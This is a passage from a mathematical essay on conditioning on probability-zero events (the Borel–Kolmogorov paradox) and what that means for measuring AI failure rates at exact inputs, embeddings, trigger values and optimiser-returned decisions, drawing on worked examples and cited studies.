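Multiplying f by a positive function h(x) that varies between inputs leaves the null event unchanged, because hf is zero exactly where f is zero. By the product rule, the gradient of hf is h∇f + f∇h. Where f = 0, the second term vanishes and the gradient has length h|∇f|. This divides each weight by the value of h at that point, and h generally doesn't cancel because it varies along the level set.

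In terms of windows, |hf| ≤ ε is the same as |f| ≤ ε/h(x), so inputs with a small h get a wider window.

This recovers the ratio answer for payments. Dividing the difference f = X − Y, which weights all amounts equally, by the limit Y gives the new feature X/Y − 1, so h = 1/Y. Since Y = X on the diagonal, the weight on amount x changes from 1 to x, and the failure rate rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The table shows other ways to rescale the same difference.

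| Feature that is 0 when X = Y | Weight on amount x | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| X − Y, in cents | constant | 0.500 |
| (X − Y) ÷ standard deviation of all the differences | constant | 0.500 |
| (X − Y) ÷ √Y | √x | 0.600 |
| (X − Y) ÷ Y | x | 0.667 |
| (X − Y) ÷ (X + Y) | x | 0.667 |

Dividing by Y and dividing by X + Y give the same rate because, on the diagonal, X + Y is just 2Y.

A practical test for a failure rate reported at an exact value is whether anyone normalised the feature by something that differs between inputs. Converting the gap between payment and limit into euros at one fixed exchange rate doesn't change the failure rate at a gap of zero, but converting each gap at that day's rate can change it, even though the same payments have a gap of zero in both currencies.

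Dividing by text length is more likely to change the answer. Suppose an evaluator computes the log-probability of a compliant answer minus that of a refusal, and wants the failure rate where the two are equal. Half the prompts at that point have 100 tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes) and a failure rate of 10%. The other half have 400 tokens and a failure rate of 40%. Conditioning on the raw difference gives 25%. If each difference is divided by the number of tokens in the prompt, a small window around zero covers a range of raw differences four times wider for the long prompts. They therefore get four times the weight, and the failure rate becomes (0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 4)/5 = 34%. Dividing an activation reading by the length of each input's own activation vector can change the answer in the same way.

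How much the rate moves depends on whether the normaliser has anything to do with failure. Let E and Cov stand for the average and the covariance along the null event, using the old weights. Then

new rate = E[r/h]/E[1/h] = old rate + Cov(r, 1/h)/E[1/h].

In the payment example, r and 1/h both equal x on the diagonal, so the shift is (1/12)/(1/2) = 1/6. If the failure rate did not depend on the size of the payment, the shift would be zero.

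We can also bound the change without knowing r. If the largest value of h on the null event is K times the smallest, the odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) can change by at most a factor of K. For example, if the year's highest exchange rate is 10% above its lowest, a failure rate of 25% on the dollar gap would be between 23.3% and 26.8% on the euro gap. With token counts that range from 50 to 5,000, K could be 100 and the bound would be nearly useless.

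All this applies when the feature equals zero. At other values, a normaliser that varies usually changes the event itself. "$100 over the limit" and "1% over the limit" describe different payments, so their failure rates can differ without paradox.

### The dispute over conditional densities

Mosegaard and Curtis call conditional densities "inadmissible", while an earlier version of their argument, *Inconsistency and Acausality of Model Selection in Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2023), calls them "ill-defined". In their simplest example, waves cross two blocks of material at unknown speeds v₁ and v₂. Given the measured travel times, all pairs of speeds in some region are equally likely. Mosegaard and Curtis ask how the common speed is distributed if v₁ = v₂. The density is constant if they work with speeds, but proportional to v² if they work with slownesses, s = 1/v, and convert back to speeds.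 If the possible speeds ran from 1 to 2 kilometres per second, the chance of a common speed above 1.5 would be 50% with the first method and 66% with the second.

The factor h explains the discrepancy. The difference in slowness, s₁ − s₂ = (v₂ − v₁)/(v₁v₂), is the difference in speed with its sign reversed, multiplied by h = 1/(v₁v₂). Where the speeds are equal, h = 1/v², so dividing the weights by h multiplies them by v². Mosegaard and Curtis take the joint density along the line v₁ = v₂ and rescale it to total 1, without naming a conditioning variable. This amounts to conditioning on v₁ − v₂ in speed coordinates and on s₁ − s₂ in slowness coordinates. If they had kept v₁ − v₂ as the variable and only rewritten the inputs as slownesses, the gradient would have restored the constant density.

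Yan and colleagues replied in March 2026 that the step is invalid, because one conditions on a random variable, not on an isolated event of probability zero. They suggest that someone who believes the blocks share a speed should start with a single unknown speed. Someone who is unsure could compare a one-speed model with a two-speed model, or use a prior that makes similar speeds more likely.

They also reject the claim that rescaling the *data* changes the conclusions. In one of Mosegaard and Curtis's examples, the estimated noise level is 0.47 with the original measurements, 1.03 when one measurement is replaced by its tangent, and 1.5 when it is replaced by its square. The probability that an unknown quantity exceeds a critical threshold is 0 with the original data and 10.7% with the tangent.

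Yan and colleagues trace this to a slope evaluated at the wrong value. Rescaling an observed measurement multiplies its density by a factor that depends on the slope of the new scale at the observed value. That factor is the same for every hypothesis about the noise, so it cancels when hypotheses are compared, as in any relabelling. Mosegaard and Curtis instead evaluate the slope at the value each hypothesis predicts, so the factor differs between hypotheses and does not cancel. Yan and colleagues seem clearly right.

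Mosegaard and Curtis (2026), in their *Response to* Yan and colleagues, defend the calculation by deriving the same result another way. Yan and colleagues answer that both derivations share the flaw. Mosegaard and Curtis accept that Kolmogorov's method removes the mathematical inconsistency, but they object, more convincingly, that its answer still depends on which σ-algebra one chooses. They argue that physical predictions shouldn't depend on a mathematical choice.

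Mosegaard and Curtis give the example of a planet that meteorites strike uniformly. An observer reports that one family of meteorites, with similar orbits, will land exactly on a given great circle. Mosegaard and Curtis say that the family's impacts per unit length must be constant along the circle, whatever σ-algebra anyone uses. There would be one true density of impacts, since people could count the craters, but it's hard to see why that density must be constant. The uniform distribution describes meteorites in general, and this family could cluster on one part of the circle, depending on its orbits.

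In October 2026, Yan and colleagues answered that the way an observation comes about determines the σ-algebra. If the observer learns which meridian circle the meteorites will hit, the conditioning variable identifies the meridian. If the observer learns only whether they will hit one special circle, it might be reasonable to give that circle a positive probability from the start, and then the ratio formula works.

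Other recent work also supports conditioning on a variable. According to *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, windows on a fixed variable have at most one limit under a standard definition, and the ambiguity lies in choosing the variable. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* proves that a sequence of windows alone can't supply a conditional probability for every event. The event X = Y has probability zero inside every window around it, so the limit gives it a probability of zero, when its probability given itself should be 1. (Failure rates avoid this problem if r is continuous, because their averages still converge to the average along the diagonal.)

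The reply from Yan and colleagues therefore establishes that conditional densities are well defined up to trivial changes and that relabelling the conditioning variable is harmless. It also implies that when there is a real observation, the conditioning variable is the quantity observed. For an evaluator using a dashboard, this could be the gap between each payment and its limit or the payment as a percentage of the limit, depending on which the dashboard shows.

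But a tester who writes "payment equals limit" in a test plan hasn't observed anything yet. According to the reply, this tester needs a conditioning variable, but the reply doesn't determine whether it should be the gap or the percentage.

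## Exact prompts and exact points in embedding space

A tester who writes "payment equals limit" has to choose a conditioning variable, but a tester who writes down one exact text prompt doesn't. A prompt is a string of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and models accept strings only up to some maximum length, so there are finitely many prompts. There are a lot of them: a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of Mistral-7B's, allows about 10⁹⁰ prompts that are 20 tokens long. But finitely many zeros can't add up to 1, so at least some prompts have positive probability. For any such prompt x, the ratio formula gives

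P(failure | input is x) = P(input is x) · r(x) ÷ P(input is x) = r(x).

The tester can skip the formula and run the prompt repeatedly, as with the exact invoice. This requires no window or limit, and it works equally well for a prompt that no user would send.

This requires x to be the complete input. Suppose a user message appears in 4% of all inputs, three quarters of the time after system prompt A and otherwise after system prompt B. If the agent fails 10% of the time with A and 50% with B, the failure rate given the message is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 50% = 20%, which isn't r(x) for either complete input. This rate is an average over a level set, the inputs that contain the message, but the input distribution fixes the weights because the message has positive probability.

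Some evaluations also remove the model's own randomness. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studies models that always output the most likely token (greedy decoding). Each prompt then either fails or doesn't, so r(x) is 0 or 1. This changes nothing for text, but it will matter for points in embedding space that lie between texts.

### From the prompt to its representation

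As a model reads a prompt, it computes a vector of numbers at each token and uses the last vector to predict the next token. These vectors look continuous, so conditioning on an exact one might seem to reintroduce events of probability zero.

Different prompts almost surely have different vectors. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves this for decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. The proof assumes that every component is *real-analytic*, meaning that near each point it equals a convergent power series. It also assumes that the initial parameters come from a distribution with a density, and that training consists of finitely many gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

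In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues take two prompts and treat the squared distance between their last-token vectors as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. They find parameters for which the distance isn't zero, so the set of parameters that give both prompts the same vector has no volume, and random initialisation has probability zero of landing in it. Training could change this only by moving a region of parameters that has volume into that set, and they show that gradient descent doesn't.

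A collision is therefore itself a null event, but it can still occur. Anyone can build one by giving two tokens the same embedding. The parameters of actual models are also floating-point numbers, which don't have a density, so for these models the tests seem at least as important as the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts with one another, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model or layer. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.620 apart, while the collision threshold was 0.000001. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the 10 prompts with the closest vectors, and again found no collisions among over 343 billion pairs.

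Rounding the vectors coarsely can give different prompts the same vector. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no such collisions after rounding the vectors to 8 bits per number, but a few after rounding them to 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in models with 4-bit weights. This makes sense, because rounding the weights only replaces one model with another, while rounding the vectors can make two distinct vectors identical.

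Without such merging, each level set of the full representation contains exactly one prompt. Conditioning on the representation is then just conditioning on the prompt, and the failure rate is r(x). Windows around the vector can't disagree either. Among the tested Llama prompts, a ball of radius 0.6 around one final-layer vector contains no other prompt, so its failure rate equals r(x) long before the radius reaches zero. (All this needs the whole vector. A single number computed from it and stored to a few digits can be the same for many prompts.)

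### Points that match no text

Two other papers, like the Qwen3 experiment, use embeddings between texts. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista and colleagues, 2025) gave Llama 3 the question "Are ★ red?", where ★ was a weighted average of the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas". As the weight shifted from one fruit to the other, the output moved smoothly from "yes" to "no". *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) replaced the whole system prompt with 128 free vectors, called a soft prompt, and adjusted them by gradient descent until the model's outputs fitted a dataset.

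As with text, a tester can measure r(x) at a point between texts by running the model repeatedly. But if every deployment input is text, that point has probability zero, and so does any window around it that is too small to reach the nearest text. The ratio formula then gives 0/0 for both the point and the window. To define a failure rate for such a window, the tester needs another distribution, for instance one made by adding random noise to the embedding.

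A tester who does that and collects results at many random points near x₀ can infer r(x₀) from them if r is continuous at x₀.

1. The failure rate in a window is an average of r over the window, so it lies between the smallest and largest values of r there.
2. Continuity at x₀ means that for any margin ε, however small, r stays within ε of r(x₀) at all points closer to x₀ than some distance δ.
3. Once the whole window is closer than δ, its failure rate is also within ε of r(x₀), whatever the window's shape and however the noise spreads its probability inside it.

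Every window that narrows to x₀ therefore gives r(x₀) in the limit. Switching to other smooth coordinates changes the windows' shapes, but they still narrow to x₀, so the limit is the same. The choice of windows mattered in the payment example because those windows narrowed to a whole diagonal and weighted its points differently, whereas here there is only one point.

In a real model, r is continuous if the model uses ordinary random sampling and answers have a maximum length. Nikolaou and colleagues show that the last-token vector is real-analytic in both the input embeddings and the parameters. With ordinary random sampling, each next-token probability therefore varies continuously with the embeddings. The probability of a complete answer is a product of next-token probabilities, and r(x) is the sum of these products over all answers that count as failures. A maximum length makes this a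 finite sum of continuous functions, which is continuous.

The argument doesn't hold under greedy decoding. Since r can only be 0 or 1, any change in it is a jump, and these jumps happen where two tokens tie for most likely.

The model's design can also make r discontinuous. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores a set of subnetworks ("experts") for each input and runs only the few with the highest scores. Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues point out in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) that two nearly identical inputs on either side of a tie between experts' scores can go to different experts and get very different outputs. Nikolaou and colleagues list 18 widely used models whose activation functions are all real-analytic, but the list includes mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, whose routing isn't analytic.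 The ties have no volume in embedding space, so when such a model samples at random, r is still continuous at almost every point, but not everywhere.

Computer arithmetic also limits how far a window can usefully shrink. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, shifted an input embedding of Llama-3.1-8B in 4,096 different directions, using 32-bit numbers. The final vector typically stayed identical to the last bit until the shift reached about 10⁻¹⁰. They also tested a square grid of points, spaced 10⁻¹⁰ apart, around a point where two tokens almost tied. About 16% of neighbouring pairs had different winning tokens, and the winners formed hundreds of disconnected patches. With greedy decoding, r at such a point depends on rounding error, so the average over a somewhat larger window is probably more informative. Rounding error should matter much less with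 random sampling, because tiny changes in the final vector make only tiny changes in the probabilities.

### A corner where the windows disagree

In this invented example, r is discontinuous at the point of interest. Let x and y be two coordinates in embedding space, measured from that point, and suppose the model fails exactly where |y| < x. The failing region is a wedge that has its tip at the origin and opens toward positive x.

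A mixture-of-experts model could behave like this. Suppose the router picks the highest-scoring of three experts, whose scores are x, y and −y. It picks the first expert exactly where x exceeds both y and −y, or |y| < x. If that expert's answers always fail and the others' never do, the model fails exactly in the wedge.

What is the failure rate at the origin, judging by small windows in which all points are equally likely?

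1. In a round window, the share of failures is the wedge's share of the full angle. The wedge runs from −45° to 45°, so the rate is 90/360 = 25%.
2. Now make the window k times longer in the x direction, so that it is an ellipse. Dividing every x by k turns the ellipse back into a circle, and the points are still equally likely, because all areas shrink by the same factor.
3. In terms of x′ = x/k, the failing region is |y| < kx′. It extends an angle of arctan(k) on each side of the axis, which is 2·arctan(k) out of 2π. The failure rate is therefore arctan(k)/π.

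| Window | k | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times longer in y | 0.1 | 3% |
| Round | 1 | 25% |
| Ten times longer in x | 10 | 47% |

The formula does not include the window's size, so the three figures stay different however narrow the window is. By choosing k, a tester can get any rate strictly between 0 and 50%. A claimed 10% failure rate at one exact prompt embedding could come from windows about three times longer in y than in x. No window symmetric about the origin can give a rate above 50%, because the mirror image of every failing point is safe.

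The model never fails at the origin, because zero is not less than zero. Running it there gives r(0, 0) = 0, which matches none of these figures.

Stretching one axis relabels the pair (x, y), but the disagreement at the origin doesn't contradict the earlier result that relabelling a feature leaves its failure rates unchanged. That result concerned the failure rate as a whole function, which Kolmogorov's condition fixes only up to changes on sets of probability zero, such as the origin. By a classical theorem of Lebesgue, windows of any one fixed shape give r in the limit at almost every point, even when r has jumps, but the origin is an exception. The disagreement there comes entirely from the jump in r. It isn't quite the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, because the level set is a single point, so there is no question of how to weight its points.

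A jump along a smooth surface causes less trouble than a corner. If the model fails exactly where x > 0, every window that is symmetric about the origin gives 50%, however long or thin it is. Ties between two experts produce surfaces like this, while a corner requires a tie among at least three. Tran Huu and colleagues show that the volume within a small distance ε of three-way ties, as a fraction of the volume near two-way ties, shrinks in proportion to ε. They also show that an input drifting at random reaches a two-way tie first, with probability one. A tester who picks points at random will therefore rarely need to worry about corners, although a search for failures might tend to find them.

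### What running the model adds

Changing the invoice agent's failure rate to 0.9 at exactly $5,000 did not violate Kolmogorov's condition. Mathematicians call each function that satisfies the condition a *version* of the conditional probability. Two versions can differ on any set of probability zero, such as the corner, so the failure rate there can be 0%, 25% or 90%. *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* describes a stricter definition by Tjur, which takes the conditional probability at a value as a limit over all sets that shrink to it. Different sets shrinking to the corner give different limits, so Tjur's definition gives no failure rate there.

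Failure rates at points between texts are much less constrained. If all deployment inputs are text, the entire space between texts has probability zero, so one version could assign a failure rate of 0 to every mixture of "apples" and "bananas", another could assign 1, and both would forecast deployment failures equally well.

Yan and colleagues call such differences trivial, and they are right for values drawn from the distribution. But a tester who deliberately enters the point (0, 0) or a soft prompt isn't drawing from the distribution, and can choose a null point whenever they like.

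The model determines the failure rate at an exact input, because it is a program that returns some distribution of answers for every input it accepts. The tester can run it at the origin and find that it doesn't fail. That failure rate of 0 is the relevant one if the worry is that somebody will supply exactly this input. If the worry is random noise around the input, the relevant rate depends on the noise. Bell-shaped noise that is ten times wider in x than in y gives 47%, the same as the ellipse.

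### The rate near a prompt

Evaluators often ask for the failure rate near a prompt to find out whether a failure is specific to one wording. For text, this rate has to be a weighted average of r over a finite set of neighbouring prompts rather than a limit, because there is a smallest possible change to a text. The result depends on the choice of neighbours and weights.

Under paraphrase, a prompt's neighbours are the prompts with the same meaning. The person or program doing the rewording determines their weights. Neighbours can have very different failure rates, as the reworded request to Phi-4 did. If only one rewording in a hundred fails often, a tester who tries ten will most likely miss it and report a failure rate close to zero.

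Under edit distance, a prompt's neighbours are the prompts that differ from it in a few tokens. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez et al., 2025) proves a kind of continuity for this distance. For any margin ε, there is a fraction δ such that changing at most that fraction of a prompt's tokens, while keeping its length and last token fixed, moves each next-token probability by at most ε. The fraction depends on the model but not on the prompt's length.

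They tested this with a string of 190 zeros that each model had to continue. Changing one zero at random never altered the predicted next token in 100 attempts per model, and changing nine rarely did.

This is reassuring for long prompts, but the smallest possible change to a 20-token prompt is 5%, which may well be above δ. The theorem also covers only the next token, whereas a failure usually depends on the whole answer. Edits of the same size can also have different effects. Pasten and colleagues found that changes near the end of the string mattered most and changes near the start hardly mattered.

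Choosing the weights is also a problem. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt has 639,980 neighbours that differ in exactly one token. Nearly all of them are garbled, and a few reverse the meaning, for instance by replacing "always" with "never". A failure rate that weighted all neighbours equally would mostly measure how the model handles typos.

**Distance between representations.** A prompt's neighbours are the prompts whose last-token vectors are close to its own. When Nikolaou and colleagues inspected the closest pairs for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, they found nearly identical pieces of Python code, most of which differed only in blank lines at the end. A tester using a small window would therefore learn more about formatting than about wording. Von Strauss measured how far the vectors move per unit of edit distance and found that, for the pairs that move least, this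 distance fell as prompts got longer. A fixed radius can therefore admit larger edits to a long prompt than to a short one.

Adding noise to a prompt's input embeddings produces neighbours that mostly match no text. Only this kind of window around a prompt x can shrink indefinitely, down to the limits of numerical precision. If the failure rate r is continuous, the average rate over the shrinking window approaches r(x), which the tester could have found by running the prompt. The tester learns something new only from a window of finite size, so the claim has to state that size.

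Suppose the failure rate r is 2% at the prompt and rises with the square of the distance s from it, as 0.02 + 0.5s². In a space with 4,096 dimensions, half the volume of a ball lies in the outermost 0.017% of its radius, so the average over the ball is almost equal to the value at its surface. The failure rate "near the prompt" is therefore about 2.5% within a distance of 0.1, 4% within 0.2 and 10% within 0.4.

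A tester also can't infer the failure rates between two prompts from the rates at those prompts. Marro and colleagues gave several models a mixture of the embeddings for apples and bananas and asked for its most common colour. Some models, including Llama 3, answered red at the apple end, green in the middle and yellow at the banana end. If "green" counted as a failure, tests on the two real fruits would miss the part of the path where the model fails most.

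## Exact trigger values, set by a tester or found by search

A tester who runs one exact prompt or embedding fixes the whole input. More often, a tester suspects that a failure depends on a single number T, such as an invoice amount, and wants to know the failure rate when T equals some value c and the rest of the input varies. The tester can *set* T to c by editing inputs and running the model on them, or *select* logged cases in which T was already close to c. The two methods can give very different failure rates.

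### Setting and selecting

In this invented example, an invoice agent gets a long prompt when the supplier attaches a contract and a short prompt otherwise. Long prompts make up 20% of all traffic, but one large supplier bills about $5,000 a month and always attaches its contract, so they make up 80% of the traffic near $5,000. At that amount, the agent fails on 30% of long prompts and 5% of short ones.

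- Selecting logged invoices near $5,000 gives a failure rate of 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%.
- Setting the amount to $5,000 on invoices drawn from all traffic gives 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

This is ordinary *confounding*, not the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. Prompt length is related to both the amount and the failures, so selecting on the amount also selects for long prompts. Narrowing the window around $5,000 or switching to log dollars doesn't bring the 25% closer to 10%. The same gap could appear with a feature whose values all have positive probability, such as the supplier's country.

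Let z stand for everything in the input except T. Both methods average r(c, z) over z, but with different weights. Selecting inputs with T near c uses the distribution of z among those inputs, while setting T to c uses whatever distribution the tester draws z from.

The 25% better predicts failures on the $5,000 invoices that the agent receives, but the 10% is more useful for finding out whether the amount itself causes failures. Suppose the agent fails on 30% of long prompts and 5% of short ones at *every* amount. Its logs would still show a failure rate of 25% near $5,000 and 10% overall, so $5,000 would look like a trigger. A tester who set the amount to $4,000 would discover the mistake, because the failure rate would be 10% there too.

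A tester who has only logs can sometimes recover the 10% by estimating the failure rates near $5,000 separately for long and short prompts, then weighting them 20% and 80%. This works only if both kinds of prompt occur near $5,000 and no unrecorded difference between invoices affects the result.

Gill and Robins (2001), in *Causal Inference for Complex Longitudinal Data*, extend this kind of calculation to continuous drug doses. The usual assumptions concern patients who received an exact dose, which has probability zero, so Gill and Robins also assume that the distribution of outcomes varies continuously with the dose. They show why this is needed with an example in which doses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 for every dose below one half and 1 for every dose above it. They construct two opposite accounts of what a dose of exactly one half would do that both fit the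 data, and conclude that nobody should ask the question in this case. An AI tester, however, can enter 0.5 and run the model to see what happens.

### The rest of the input

A tester who sets T directly doesn't need a window around the value, but still has to choose a distribution for the rest of the input. This choice can matter a lot when T is prompt length, because the tester has to choose what to add to make a prompt longer.

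In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted filler between the information and the question in short problems. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the problem word for word in 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, and when the researchers masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, so they concluded that length alone reduces accuracy.

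Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disagrees, at least for looking up a fact. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long prompt and asked small open models for the code. These are the failure rates of Qwen2.5-1.5B, counting any wrong answer as a failure:

| Filler | Prompt length | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text, visible | 32,000 tokens | 1–4% |
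| The same text, masked | 32,000 tokens | 46–52% |
| Sentences giving other codes | 8,000 to 32,000 tokens | 79–89% |

Some of the competing sentences gave a different code for the river itself, and these caused most of the drop in performance. Liu attributes the effect of masking to the long gaps it leaves between token positions, which did not occur in training.

Liu's result shows that "the failure rate at 32,000 tokens" has no single value until someone specifies the filler. It doesn't show that length is harmless in other tasks. On multiple-choice questions padded to 4,096 tokens, the same model's accuracy fell from 59.1% without padding to 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with masked text and 36.0% with blank space. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) also found that some models were sensitive to the kind of padding, with particularly large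 drops for English text.

Spirtes and Scheines describe the same problem in medicine in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. In their invented example, total cholesterol is medium if a person has either high HDL and low LDL or low HDL and high LDL. The probability of heart disease is 0.1 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. A treatment that sets total cholesterol to medium could therefore lead to either probability, depending on how it works. Among people whose total cholesterol is already medium, the probability is about 0.61, given the frequencies in the example.

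Spirtes and Scheines think the most informative answer is the whole range of possible effects, and they warn that a randomised trial would produce just one of them, with no sign that there are others. The ambiguity would be harmless if both combinations led to the same probability of heart disease. Similarly, the distribution of the rest of the input doesn't matter if r is the same everywhere on the level set.

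Even an invoice amount is hard to change on its own. If a tester changes the total to $5,000 but leaves line items that add up to $3,200, the agent may react to the mismatch. Rescaling the line items avoids this but changes more of the input.

### When the trigger is a match

Selecting cases with T near c avoids the paradox because T itself is the conditioning variable. The paradox arises when the trigger is a relation between two varying quantities, such as a payment equal to its limit. In the earlier payment example, selecting near-matches by the difference between payment and limit gave a failure rate of 1/2, while selecting them by the ratio gave 2/3.

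A tester who sets up exact matches doesn't need windows, but has to decide whether to change the payment or the limit. Suppose payments and limits are independent, with payments tending to be small (density 2(1 − x)) and limits tending to be large (density 2y). The agent still fails with probability equal to the payment (in units of $10,000).

| How the tester gets matches | Weight on a common value x | Failure rate |
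|---|---|---|
| Change each payment to equal its limit | x | 2/3 |
| Change each limit to equal its payment | 1 − x | 1/3 |
| Select cases with a difference near 0 | x(1 − x) | 1/2 |
| Select cases with a ratio near 1 | x²(1 − x) | 3/5 |

The rates of 2/3 and 1/3 differ because changing the payments leaves the distribution of limits unchanged, while changing the limits leaves the distribution of payments unchanged. Only the gap between 1/2 and 3/5 is due to the paradox, since the shape of the windows is the only difference in how those two rates are obtained.

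### Why random tests miss an exact trigger

Ordinary software can fail at exactly one value. If one rule sends payments above $5,000 to a manager and another approves payments below $5,000, neither rule covers a payment of exactly $5,000. A tester who doesn't suspect this value will probably miss the failure.

Suppose T has density 1 around c, and a run counts as a hit if T is within 0.0001 of c on either side.

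1. The window has width 0.0002, so each run hits it with probability p = 0.0002.
2. The chance that m independent runs all miss is (1 − p)^m, which is approximately e^(−pm).
3. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this must be at most 0.05, so m must be about ln(20)/p = 3.00/0.0002, or 15,000 runs.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the same calculation in general form and finds that detecting a trigger with probability 0.001 takes 2,996 runs. A tolerance ten times narrower requires ten times as many runs. With no tolerance, p is 0, so every run misses with probability 1 and no number of runs is enough.

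If the agent fails on every input with T = c and on no others, the average of r is exactly 0, because those inputs have total probability zero. But a tester who sets T to c will see a failure on the first run.

More efficient sampling doesn't solve this, because if the failure probability is zero, the best any such method can do is report zero. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, repeatedly shift samples towards partial answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ by breaking each one into a product of larger conditional probabilities. Nine factors of 0.1 multiply to 10⁻⁹, for example, but no finite number of positive factors multiplies to zero.

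That zero applies only to the distribution the tester sampled from. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow and then driven in a snowy region. The difference between testing and deployment can be even greater for exact values. If a test generator draws amounts from a continuous range, exactly $5,000 has probability zero. But if one real invoice in two hundred is for exactly $5,000 and the agent always fails on those, it will fail on 0.5% of invoices in deployment.

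Failures of probability zero could also be spread throughout the input space. Szegedy and colleagues suggested this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) as a possible explanation for adversarial examples, inputs that fool a classifier although they are barely distinguishable from ones it gets right. Such inputs might be so improbable that they never appear in a test set, yet lie close to virtually every test case, just as there are rational numbers close to every real number.

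*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) turns the comparison into a classifier that decides whether a number is positive or negative. It is right about every irrational number and wrong about every rational one. A random real number is irrational with probability one, so the measured error rate is zero, although there are errors arbitrarily close to every test point. (Every floating-point number is rational, so on an actual computer this classifier would always be wrong.)

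The same paper raises the question of what mechanism would create such pockets in a neural network. If r is continuous, the pockets can't be isolated points, because r must also be close to 1 near any point where it equals 1. They could still be far too small for random tests to find, but a search might find them.

### Decisions that an optimiser returns

Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, studied failures produced by a search that isn't looking for them. In one of their problems, an engineer wants the cheapest pipe design that keeps the pressure in a water network high enough. Checking a design requires a slow simulation, so the optimiser uses a learned approximation and returns the cheapest design that the approximation accepts. A failure is a returned design that violates the true requirement.

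Engineers often add a safety margin q when they approximate a true requirement h(x) ≤ 0 by ĥ(x) ≤ 0. They measure the error h(x) − ĥ(x) at a sample of random designs, set q near the 90th percentile of these errors, and require ĥ(x) + q ≤ 0. The margin *covers* a design x if h(x) ≤ ĥ(x) + q, and it covers a new random design with probability at least about 90%.

Thind and colleagues prove that this guarantee puts no limit on how often the returned designs fail. Their example uses points (u, v) spread evenly over a unit square. The true requirement is u + v ≤ 1, but the approximation omits u and requires only v ≤ 1. The error is then u, so the margin is about 0.9 and the optimiser must keep v at or below 0.1. Suppose every cost function favours large v, but some favour small u and others large u. The optimiser then returns either (0, 0.1), which meets the true requirement, or (1, 0.1), which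 fails. If 70% of the cost functions favour large u, 70% of the returned points fail, even though the margin covers 90% of random points.

In this example, every returned point lies exactly on the boundary v = 0.1, where a randomly sampled point has probability zero of landing. Two distributions are *mutually singular* if some set has probability 1 under one of them and 0 under the other. Thind and colleagues prove that the returned and sampled points have mutually singular distributions if the optimiser always stops on the boundary and the errors have a continuous distribution.

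1. By assumption, the boundary ĥ(x) + q = 0 contains every returned point, so it has probability 1 for returned points.
2. Each possible value of q gives a different boundary, and these boundaries don't overlap. By Easwaran's counting argument, it is therefore possible to list all the values of q whose boundaries have positive probability for sampled points.
3. The margin q is one of the errors in the random sample. Since the errors are continuous, q has probability zero of equalling any value on that list, so the actual boundary almost surely has probability 0 for sampled points.

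This rules out a standard correction, weighting each sampled point by how much more likely the optimiser is to return it than sampling is to draw it. Reweighting worked for the invoice logs because both long and short prompts occurred near $5,000. Here, the weights would have to turn a probability of 0 into 1, but zero multiplied by any weight is still zero. The correction fails even if only some returned points lie on the boundary. In one of their studies, 64% of the returned points for a chemical reactor and 70% for a chemical plant were within 10⁻⁶ of the boundary.

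In 30 runs on the reactor and the plant, 90% margins covered between 89.5% and 99% of random inputs. Their coverage of the returned decisions was below 90% in 26 of those runs and as low as 17%. On the water network, adding a margin reduced the share of returned designs that failed only from 50.7% to 48.5%.

Being close to the boundary doesn't explain most of this loss. Thind and colleagues compared the returned decisions with random inputs about as close to the boundary. In almost every run, the margin covered more of the random inputs, by 12 to 70 percentage points. When they added a penalty that pulled the optimiser towards a safe point, coverage rose to 100% in 28 of the 30 runs.

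So the main problem is where on the boundary the optimiser stops. Conditioning on the boundary through a shrinking window would average over the whole boundary, with weights that depend on the input distribution and the window. The optimiser instead stops at the points that are easiest to reach, which may be where the approximation is most wrong. No window is likely to weight the boundary as the optimiser does unless the choice of window takes the optimiser into account.

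They solve this by sampling optimisation problems instead of designs. They draw 300 new cost functions, run the optimiser on each, and check the results against the true requirement. They approve a margin for a target failure rate of 12% only if at most 19 of the 300 results fail. They tested 22 of the approved margins on fresh problems, and the highest failure rate was 5%.

### From engineering designs to adversarial prompts

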